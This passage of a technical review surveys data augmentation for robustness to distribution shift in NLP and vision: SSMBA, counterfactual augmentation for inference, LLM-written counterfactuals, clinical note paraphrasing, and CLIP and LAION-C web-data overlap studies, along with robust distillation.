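Ng, Cho and Ghassemi (2020), in *SSMBA*, start from the idea that natural sentences are a tiny part of all possible strings of words. Their method damages a sentence and then returns it to a natural one nearby:

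1. Select some of the words at random. Blank out 80% of them, replace 10% with random words and leave 10% alone.
2. Let a masked language model, which has learned to fill in missing words from their context, rebuild the sentence.
3. Keep the original label, or let a model trained on the original data choose a new one.
4. Repeat until there are five new versions of each sentence.

The relabelling in step 3 is useful because the language model fills each blank with a likely word, whatever the label. It could complete "the service was" with "terrible" or "excellent".

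These methods suit different shifts. The table gives expectations based on how the methods work, not measured gains.

| Shift | Augmentation that could cover it | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | Random keyboard slips | Real slips depend on the writer and the device |
| Dialect | Paraphrase into the dialect by a language model | The model may write the dialect badly, and back-translation tends to return standard wording |
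| Topic | Filling blanks with other nouns | New sentences stay close to the original topic |
| Genre | Paraphrase in another style | The paraphrase may change facts |

### Results on reviews and inference

Ng and colleagues trained models on one domain, such as reviews of one category of Amazon products, and tested them on the others. They did the same with restaurant and film reviews and with two inference datasets. MNLI covers ten sources of written and spoken English, and ANLI consists of examples that people wrote to fool existing models. The table gives accuracy on new domains. CBERT also fills blanks with a language model, but first trains that model to choose words that fit the sentence's label.

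| Augmentation | Reviews, recurrent network (%) | Reviews, convolutional network (%) | MNLI, RoBERTa (%) | ANLI, RoBERTa (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2 | 67.6 | 80.6 | 43.8 |
| Random word edits | 63.6 | 65.7 | 80.3 | 42.8 |
| CBERT | 66.6 | 67.5 | 80.3 | 43.5 |
| Back-translation | 66.5 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 42.9 |
| SSMBA | 67.3 | 68.3 | 82.4 | 43.8 |

Random word edits reduced accuracy in every column. They also lowered the review models' accuracy on familiar domains by about 2.5 points, so they probably removed information about the rating itself. One exception was the convolutional network on film reviews, where the shift was between short excerpts and full-length reviews. Random edits raised its out-of-distribution accuracy from 72.1% to 74.2%.

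SSMBA performed best or tied for best throughout, but much of its advantage may come from classifying better in general. On MNLI it gained 1.8 points on new domains and 1.4 on familiar ones. On ANLI it gained almost six points on familiar data and nothing on new data. Its relative robustness is therefore positive on most of these datasets, but the evidence for effective robustness is weak.

### Counterfactual augmentation

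Counterfactual augmentation makes a minimal edit to an example so that its label changes, then adds the edited example to the training set with the new label. This is meant to break links between the label and spurious features.

SNLI, a large inference dataset based on photo captions, has many such links. Its creators asked workers to write one true, one false and one possibly true statement about each caption, and workers often used negation to write the false one. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, found that "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training hypotheses, always in a contradiction. A model given only the hypotheses had 61.6% accuracy, compared with about 33% for guessing.

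Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had workers revise either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI examples. If a worker changes only the premise, the same hypothesis appears with two labels, so its wording alone no longer determines the label. The accuracy of a model that saw only the hypotheses fell from 69% to 44% when it was trained on the combined original and revised data.

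The augmented data also helped on revised test examples. A model trained on 8,300 original and revised pairs had 67.1% accuracy on them, compared with 55.4% for one trained on 8,300 original pairs and 64.3% for one trained on 500,000. On unrevised pairs, the augmented model was less accurate than the model trained on 8,300 original pairs (73.5% compared with 77.8%). The revised test pairs came from the same editing procedure as the revised training pairs, so testing on them resembles testing an image model on a corruption it trained on.

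### The comparison with ordinary data

MNLI is a harder test because its sentences come from other sources. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on three sets: the 8,300 augmented pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs the workers had started from. They trained the model on each set 20 times with varied settings.

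Training on the augmented set gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on the 1,700 originals, but no higher than training on the ordinary set of equal size. This may be because minimal edits reuse most of the original wording. The augmented set contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, about twice as many as the originals but only 70% as many as the ordinary set. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that editing an example takes workers about as long as writing a new one, in which case there is no obvious reason to pay for edits.

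The counterfactuals hurt performance on one challenge test, which adds "and false is not true" to every hypothesis. This phrase introduces a negation without changing the answer. The augmented model did worse than both of the others, including the one trained on only 1,700 pairs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the edits strengthened the link between negation and contradiction that they were meant to weaken.

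### Why incomplete edits can backfire

Joshi and He attribute the poor results to how few features the edits cover. If the only pair in the training data changes "eating" to "drinking", every other word appears equally often with both labels. A simple word-counting model then gives those words no weight. This is correct for "lady" but not for "two", so the model will miss the contradiction when an edit changes "two" to "three".

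To test this, they sorted the edits into types and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, using 700 original examples and 700 edits. The table gives accuracy on edits of each type.

| Training data | Word replaced (%) | Words inserted (%) | Number changed (%) | Negation changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Edits that replace words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
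| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 71.3 | 66.8 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by four points and lowered it on negations by 14. Training on edits that replaced whole phrases transferred better, probably because they include many kinds of change. Variation between runs reached five points in some cells, so the smaller differences are uncertain. In a further test, adding more types of edit improved accuracy on MNLI even though the number of examples stayed at 1,400.

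Fan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Unlock the Potential of Counterfactually-Augmented Data in Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, call this effect myopia and describe it with a linear classifier. Let $\Phi_e$ be the weights of the useful features that workers edit, $\Phi_u$ those of useful features they leave alone, and $\Phi_r$ those of spurious features. An ideal classifier uses the first two groups. Ordinary training uses all three, while counterfactual training uses only the edited features. The cosine similarity of each to the ideal classifier is

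$$\cos\theta_{\text{ordinary}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{|\Phi_r|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2+|\Phi_u|^2}}}\qquad\qquad \cos\theta_{\text{counterfactual}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\dfrac{|\Phi_u|^2}{|\Phi_e|^2}}}$$

If $|\Phi_e|$ and $|\Phi_r|$ are both 1 and the unedited features are minor ($|\Phi_u|=0.5$), counterfactual training has a similarity to the ideal of 0.89, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training. If the unedited features are important ($|\Phi_u|=2$), the similarities are 0.45 and 0.91, respectively. Fan and colleagues expect counterfactuals to work better for sentiment than for inference, because fewer features decide a review's label. They also add two constraints to training, one of which favours features that work on both the original and the augmented data, and report out-of-distribution gains of 1.0% to 5.9%.

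The benefit of counterfactuals also depends on how much other data the model has trained on. Joshi and He found that they helped on MNLI only with fewer than about 2,000 training examples. On the full set, BERT had 60.2% accuracy with counterfactuals and 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on more text, had 70.0% with counterfactuals and 73.8% without them.

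Crowdsourced edits can also strengthen existing spurious correlations. Joshi and He found that after workers added their edits, an even larger share of the hypotheses with negation words were contradictions. On MNLI examples that contain a negation but aren't contradictions, accuracy was 55.7% after training with counterfactuals and 63.3% after training with the same amount of ordinary data.

### Looser rewrites of reviews

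If minimal edits add too little variety, freer rewrites may do better. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) tried this with film reviews in *NeuroCounterfactuals*. Their program picks out the terms for what a review discusses, such as "movie" and "plot devices", and requires the new review to include them. A language model trained only on reviews of the opposite sentiment then writes the rest.

With the size of the training set held constant, one version of the method raised accuracy on Amazon reviews from 90.4% to 91.8%, on Twitter posts from 77.9% to 78.9%, and on Yelp reviews from 94.7% to 94.9%. Training on minimal edits from two earlier programs gave lower accuracy on all three. Human edits gave the highest accuracy on Twitter, at 80.3%. The Twitter differences are uncertain because those results varied by more than a percentage point between training runs.

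A second version keeps more of the original wording. In a small manual check, only about half of its rewrites changed the sentiment, so many had the wrong label. This version still improved accuracy about as much as the first. The gain may therefore come partly from new wording rather than from breaking spurious links.

### Counterfactuals from large language models

Large language models make counterfactuals cheap enough to aim at particular spurious features. Román Jaimes first finds two-word phrases $w$ that give away a label $l$, using the score

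$$\ln\big(\text{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\ln\frac{P(l\mid w)}{P(l)}$$

For "nobody is" and contradiction, this score is about $\ln 1784\times\ln 3\approx8.2$. The phrase "in the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42% of the hypotheses containing it are contradictions, so its score is about 2.2. If the score used the plain count instead of its logarithm, "in the" would rank above "nobody is" because it is so common.

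GPT-5 mini then rewrites the premise of each selected example and leaves the hypothesis unchanged. For instance, it changes a premise about boys jumping on a trampoline to say they are jumping "inside", which makes the hypothesis "The boys are outside" false. Two language models check every rewrite, and the program keeps only those that both accept. In the resulting validation pairs, the phrase "nobody is" appears with the contradiction label exactly half the time.

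Román Jaimes scored models by consistency, the share of pairs in which the model labels both the original and the rewrite correctly. Fine-tuning a small model on the pairs raised consistency from 63.5% to 81.0%, but accuracy on ordinary SNLI fell from 89.4% to 84.1%. Mixing in an equal number of ordinary examples, newly drawn for each epoch, gave the same consistency and kept ordinary accuracy at 88.4%. The same pipeline built the training and test pairs from SNLI, so the result shows that the model can unlearn chosen phrases. It is weak evidence of better accuracy in a new domain and does not show whether the edits avoid myopia.

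### Results in six languages

In *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three language models generate counterfactuals in six languages, either directly or by writing them in English and translating them. They then trained multilingual BERT with each set and measured robustness on the human edits from Kaushik and colleagues, translated into the other languages. The table gives accuracy on inference, with one figure for each generator (Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-27B and Llama3.3-70B).

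| Test language | No augmentation (%) | Generated directly (%) | Translated from English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 38 | 36, 38, 30 | 40, 40, 40 |
| Arabic | 40 | 48, 44, 46 | 32, 34, 38 |
| Hindi | 30 | 30, 24, 38 | 34, 34, 28 |
| Swahili | 38 | 48, 38, 42 | 36, 42, 40 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that directly generated counterfactuals reduced robustness in English and raised it in Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. But the Hindi results are mixed, and with translated counterfactuals, English improves and Arabic gets worse. Every score is a multiple of two, which suggests a test of about 50 examples. The standard error would then be about seven points, nearly as large as the biggest changes. The task has three possible answers, so 38% accuracy is barely better than guessing. We can't tell from these figures whether counterfactuals help more in some languages than in others.

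On the ordinary inference test, augmentation with directly generated counterfactuals raised English accuracy by 1.2 to 2.4 points and lowered Swahili accuracy by 1.3 to 3.8. Faulty counterfactuals probably contributed to the losses. The generators sometimes copied the input unchanged, wrote in the wrong language, produced self-contradictory text or added a "not" that didn't change the label. Removing the copies and wrong-language texts improved accuracy slightly in the languages tested.

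### Factual errors in clinical notes

A fluent paraphrase can change the facts a label depends on. In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to rephrase hospital notes without changing any medical information. The rephrased notes lost 49% of the original medical terms and gained new ones equal in number to 59% of the original terms. Some of these changes were only synonyms, but when Cho and colleagues counted medical concepts instead of words, the notes still lost 44% and gained 29%. One rephrased note mentioned supplemental oxygen that wasn't in the original.

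Their remedy is to have a small medical model mark the terms that must not change before the language model rewrites the rest. If the medical model finds a share $r$ of the critical terms, the language model alters marked terms with probability $\varepsilon$, and it alters unmarked ones with probability $p$, the expected share of altered terms is at most

$$r\varepsilon+(1-r)p$$

With $r=0.8$, $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $p=0.5$, this is $0.08+0.10=0.18$, compared with 0.5 without marking. In practice, the method kept 79% of the medical terms, and the number of added terms fell to 33% of the original total.

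Cho and colleagues then trained two models on the notes. The last column gives the typical size of the error in predicting how many days a patient would stay.

| Model and augmentation | Readmission accuracy (%) | Mortality accuracy (%) | Length-of-stay error (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, none | 52.6 | 91.1 | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3, synonyms and scientific names | 52.4 | 90.2 | 17.6 |
| Qwen-3, plain paraphrase | 52.0 | 90.7 | 16.4 |
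| Qwen-3, marked terms | 59.9 | 91.7 | 15.6 |
| BERT, none | 72.1 | 89.7 | 15.4 |
| BERT, synonyms and scientific names | 72.2 | 90.0 | 15.0 |
| BERT, plain paraphrase | 73.6 | 91.6 | 13.6 |
| BERT, marked terms | 75.7 | 92.9 | 13.1 |

Plain paraphrasing helped BERT on all three tasks despite the errors, perhaps because the extra variety reduced overfitting. It lowered Qwen-3's accuracy on two tasks, but by less than the uncertainty in the results. Protecting the medical terms gave the best average result every time. Cho and colleagues suggest that the method would help at new hospitals, but the experiment doesn't test that because all the notes came from the same dataset.

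### Do simple edits help large language models?

In the experiments on clinical notes, replacing words with synonyms or scientific names changed the accuracy of Qwen-3, a large language model, by less than a point when predicting readmission and mortality, well within the uncertainty. Random word edits lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a much smaller pretrained model, by only 0.3 points on new MNLI domains.

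The risk is greater when training is meant to teach a language model new facts. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) avoids word edits and paraphrases because they may alter the words that carry a fact. If a random edit changes a date or a dose, the model has no other source for the correct one.

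## Does augmentation still matter for models pretrained on web data?

Models pretrained on web data need augmentation less than models trained only on ImageNet, because web data already includes blurred, compressed and hand-drawn images. Augmentation can still help when researchers fine-tune such a model on a narrow dataset or use it to train a smaller one. There is little direct evidence about augmentation for images that are rare on the web, such as those from specialised sensors.

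### Overlap between web data and test sets

The largest model in *DINOv3* (2025), a family of vision models pretrained on web images, has a mean corruption error of 19.6 on ImageNet-C, compared with 53.6 for a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. But web collections contain many noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures, as well as drawings and paintings. A good score on ImageNet-C or ImageNet-R may therefore mean that a model handles new conditions, or only that it trained on similar images.

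*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) tested the second explanation on CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned web images. One test set was ImageNet-Sketch, which contains black-and-white drawings of ImageNet's classes. About 3% of these drawings had near-copies in LAION-400M. CLIP correctly classified up to 69% of the drawings with near-copies, but only 35% of those least like anything in the collection.

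They then retrained CLIP without the closest matches. If $s(t,x)$ is the cosine similarity between the features of a test image $t$ and a training image $x$, they removed every web image for which, for at least one test image,

$$s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x')$$

For example, if the ImageNet photograph closest to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, every web image with a higher similarity to that sketch is removed. The remaining web images are no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is. Removing 8.3 million of about 201 million images this way lowered CLIP's accuracy on the sketches from 50.2% to 44.8%. An ImageNet model with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs would score about 14%, so close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

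Removing the closest matches to a sketch of a dog still leaves sketches of cats and cars. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) found that renditions made up at least 6.4% of the earlier pruned collection. The paper used a classifier trained to separate photographs from renditions to build a set of 57 million photographs. The table compares CLIP models trained on this set and on two others of the same size, using test sets that had also been cleaned of images in the wrong style.

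| Training images | Accuracy on photographs (%) | Accuracy on renditions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random web images | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP needs some drawings in its training data, but they don't have to be near-copies of the test drawings. Random web images, of which an estimated 8% to 14% were renditions, worked almost as well as the set with 23% renditions. This resembles Mintun and colleagues' finding that the presence of similar training images matters more than their number.

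On new photographs, by contrast, the model trained only on photographs had as much effective robustness as models trained on all kinds of web images. Variety among photographs seems to be enough for that kind of shift. This fits Taori and colleagues' finding that larger and more varied datasets sometimes helped where other methods didn't.

### LAION-C

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) built a test from six distortions they expected to be rare on the web. They applied each at five intensities to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad classes, such as birds and boats, and tested 58 models and 19 people. The table gives average accuracy for the best person and for one large vision transformer before and after it was fine-tuned on the same distortions. The transformer had already been pretrained on LAION-2B and then ImageNet.

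| Distortion | Effect on the image | Best person (%) | Model before (%) | Model after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a photograph of similar colour | 58.0 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image in short strokes | 55.3 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts areas sideways and separates the colours | 78.7 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of alternate squares | 63.4 | 88.2 | 97.8 |
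| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 40.4 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | Pastes on small pieces of other photographs | 35.7 | 24.6 | 67.4 |

The best of the 58 models averaged 67.5% without this fine-tuning, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 19.9% for a ResNet-50. People did better than most models on mosaics and glitches, but models did better on the stickers and shapes, perhaps by using the visible background.

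Li and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. They easily found images like those in ImageNet-C when they searched LAION. Models had lower and more varied accuracy on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. The Fréchet Inception Distance from LAION was also larger for LAION-C, at about 70, than for ImageNet-C, at about 40.

The last two comparisons don't separate the effect of a distortion being unfamiliar from the effect of it being severe. Li and colleagues made the strongest distortions so severe that either people or a standard vision transformer could only guess. Severe distortion lowers accuracy and changes an image's features even when the type of distortion is familiar. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem in ImageNet-C-bar by matching its difficulty to that of ImageNet-C.

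### Training on the test distortions

Fine-tuning on more than 336,000 distorted ImageNet training images showed that most of the distorted pictures still contain enough information to identify the object, and that a large pretrained model can learn to use it. Accuracy on undistorted photographs fell only from 99.8% to 99.2%. The size of the gain on stickers is uncertain, because the overall accuracies are 24.6% before fine-tuning and 67.4% after, but the paper's breakdown by intensity averages about 45% and 61%.

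Li and colleagues trained the model on all six distortions, so these gains don't show whether training on mosaics and stickers would help with a new one. They suspect that the fine-tuned model uses spurious features, and ask researchers not to train on LAION-C except for analysis. The code is public, however, and *Back to Source* (2026) has already used it to distort other datasets for tests of models that keep adapting during use.

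### Results from 2026

*Semantic Apertures* (Vadaei, Shirian and Sabokrou, 2026) tested a new distortion that looks like the shape of an object wiped into a fogged mirror. An unrelated scene shows through the clear area, so the colours and textures there give no clue to the object. CLIP's accuracy fell from 80.7% on the original photographs to 5.9% on the distorted images, and that of SigLIP 2, a newer model of the same kind, from 91.0% to 23.1%.

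Newer general-purpose models did much better when they had to choose from ten answers. Google's gemini-3.8-flash identified 79.3% of the objects and OpenAI's gpt-6-luna identified 51.6%, compared with 69.9% for people. It isn't clear how much of this is generalisation, because the training data of these two models isn't public.

Training on stylised images, which is supposed to encourage the use of shape, did not help in this test. Even on plain black shapes against grey, a ResNet-50 trained this way had 21.3% accuracy, compared with 32.2% for an ordinary one. The model trained on stylised images was also less accurate on the original photographs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of style.

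Training on the mirror images themselves helped more. A simple classifier trained on DINOv2's features of these images reached 36.4% accuracy on new ones across 100 classes. Classifiers trained on the plain shapes scored at most 12.2% with any model's features. As with LAION-C, some of the necessary information was available, but models needed training on the test condition to use it.

Common changes to an image can also still cause errors. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested open models that answer questions about pictures. On one set of questions, severe darkening lowered nine models' scores by an average of only 1.6 points, while mild glass blur lowered them by 8.1. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling or geometrically distorting the image.

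Saxena and colleagues recommend training that covers such changes, but they did not test it. The labels would need care, because turning a picture upside down changes the correct answers to questions about position. This may explain some of the loss from that change, which was among the most harmful.

### Augmentation during fine-tuning

In *An Empirical Study on Distribution Shift Robustness*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2022) trained 1,330 models to compare seven pretrained networks and five fine-tuning methods: standard augmentation, Mixup, a version of Mixup that accounts for groups in the data, GroupDRO, and CORAL, which encourages similar features in every domain. The table shows the range of accuracy across networks (averaged over methods) and across methods (averaged over networks).

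| Dataset and score | Seven pretrained networks (%) | Five methods (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 81.7–89.5 | 82.4–88.0 |
| FMoW, worst region | 35.3–39.3 | 36.6–37.7 |
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 82.2–94.3 | 90.3–91.4 |

The choice of pretrained network mattered more than the choice of method, especially on Camelyon17. The better network was not always the one pretrained on more data. The best network on both satellite images and tissue slides was pretrained to fill in hidden patches of 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, and it slightly outperformed one pretrained on 14 million labelled images.

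This comparison has no baseline of ordinary training without augmentation, so it doesn't show how much augmentation adds. Liu and colleagues do include that baseline, using each dataset's default network. On Camelyon17, accuracy was 70.8% without augmentation, 82.0% with RandAugment and 91.8% with Mixup. Mixup's gain is well beyond the usual variation between runs. On iWildCam, neither method added as much as a point.

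All seven networks were pretrained on ImageNet or its larger version, not on web-scale data. Later work also found gains during fine-tuning, for example from interleaved noise.

### Passing robustness to a smaller model

Distillation trains a small student model to imitate the predictions of a large teacher. Even if the teacher is robust, the student may not be if its training images cover too few conditions. *Improving Knowledge Distillation Under Unknown Covariate Shift Through Confidence-Guided Data Augmentation* (Popp, Laube and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with ConfiG, which generates images that the teacher classifies correctly but the student doesn't.

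ConfiG uses Stable Diffusion to edit a training photograph towards a different class, such as turning a water bird over water into a land bird over water. It then adjusts the image to reduce

$$f(x)_y^2+\big(1-t(x)_y\big)^2$$

where $f(x)_y$ and $t(x)_y$ are the probabilities that the student and the teacher give to the intended class $y$. If the student gives 0.9 and the teacher 0.95, the total is about 0.81, and the image would teach the student little. If the student gives 0.2 and the teacher 0.9, the total is only 0.05. The student probably relies on something spurious in the second image, such as the water, while the teacher's confidence suggests that the label is right.

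Popp and colleagues tested this on three datasets with whole groups missing from training. In the first, the task was to label photographs of celebrities as male or female, but all the women in training were young and blond and all the men were old and not blond. In the second, the training images showed only water birds over water and land birds over land. In the third, the training images showed sports in different places from those in the test images. The teacher was a large CLIP model, and the student was a small vision transformer.

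| Student's training images | Faces, worst group (%) | Birds, worst group (%) | Sports (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, random crops | 53.4 | 13.0 | 37.7 |
| Real, stronger crops, flips and AutoAugment | 72.2 | 25.2 | 61.7 |
| Real, stronger crops, flips and Mixup | 74.4 | 37.2 | 61.7 |
| ConfiG, random crops | 88.2 | 39.5 | 58.7 |
| ConfiG, stronger crops, flips and Mixup | 90.0 | 51.6 | 68.8 |
| Teacher's own accuracy | 91.9 | 93.8 | 95.7 |

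Ordinary augmentation did better than ConfiG with simple crops on the sports photographs and came close on birds. Combining the two worked best on all three datasets, although the student remained about 42 points behind its teacher on the worst group of birds.

Popp and colleagues compared ConfiG with six other diffusion methods but not with retrieved photographs. Since the teacher can label any picture, web photographs of water birds on land might have worked as well as generated ones. ConfiG also depends on a teacher that is accurate in the missing condition, so it is least suited to images that the teacher's training data barely covers.

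*Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (Alexis, Giannopoulos and Gunopulos, 2026) uses distillation for severely damaged images. The teacher and student begin as copies of one pretrained network. The teacher receives the clean image and the student a distorted version. The student learns to produce the teacher's features for the whole image and for each patch, and to give weight to the same regions. Like AugMix's consistency loss, this step needs no labels. The student is then fine-tuned on labelled, distorted images.

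On blurred images from 100 ImageNet classes, this raised accuracy from 80.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 83.9%. The gain was much larger on blurred Camelyon17 slides, from 59.7% to 74.8%. But each network handles only one known type of distortion and is tested on the same type it was trained on. The results therefore show that the method prepares a model for an expected distortion better than ordinary fine-tuning does, but they don't show that it makes the model robust to new ones.

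### Is broad data enough?

*You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning* (Moutakanni, Oquab et al., 2024) provides some of the best evidence that broad data can replace hand-made augmentation. Methods like DINOv2, which learn from unlabelled images, normally use several strong augmentations. Moutakanni and colleagues used only cropping, without resizing, and still reached state-of-the-art results when the training set was large enough. This result concerns pretraining, however, and a hospital fine-tuning a model on a few thousand slides doesn't have that much data.

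The CLIP experiments also show that 57 million photographs did not make up for the absence of drawings, so a web collection may prepare a model just as poorly for other kinds of image it lacks. In Alexis and colleagues' tests, a CLIP network pretrained on hundreds of millions of web images reached 74.6% on blurred aerial photographs after adaptation and fine-tuning, while a network pretrained only on ImageNet reached 84.7% with ordinary fine-tuning. Broad pretraining therefore didn't guarantee the better result, though the data may not be the cause of the difference, since the two networks had different architectures.

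For specialised sensors, most evidence for augmentation comes from models without web pretraining. Mild noise improved tumour detection in infrared images, and TrivialAugment improved palm vein recognition. The closest test of a web-pretrained model used tissue slides, where stain colour jitter still cut a large CLIP model's errors at a new hospital by over a quarter.
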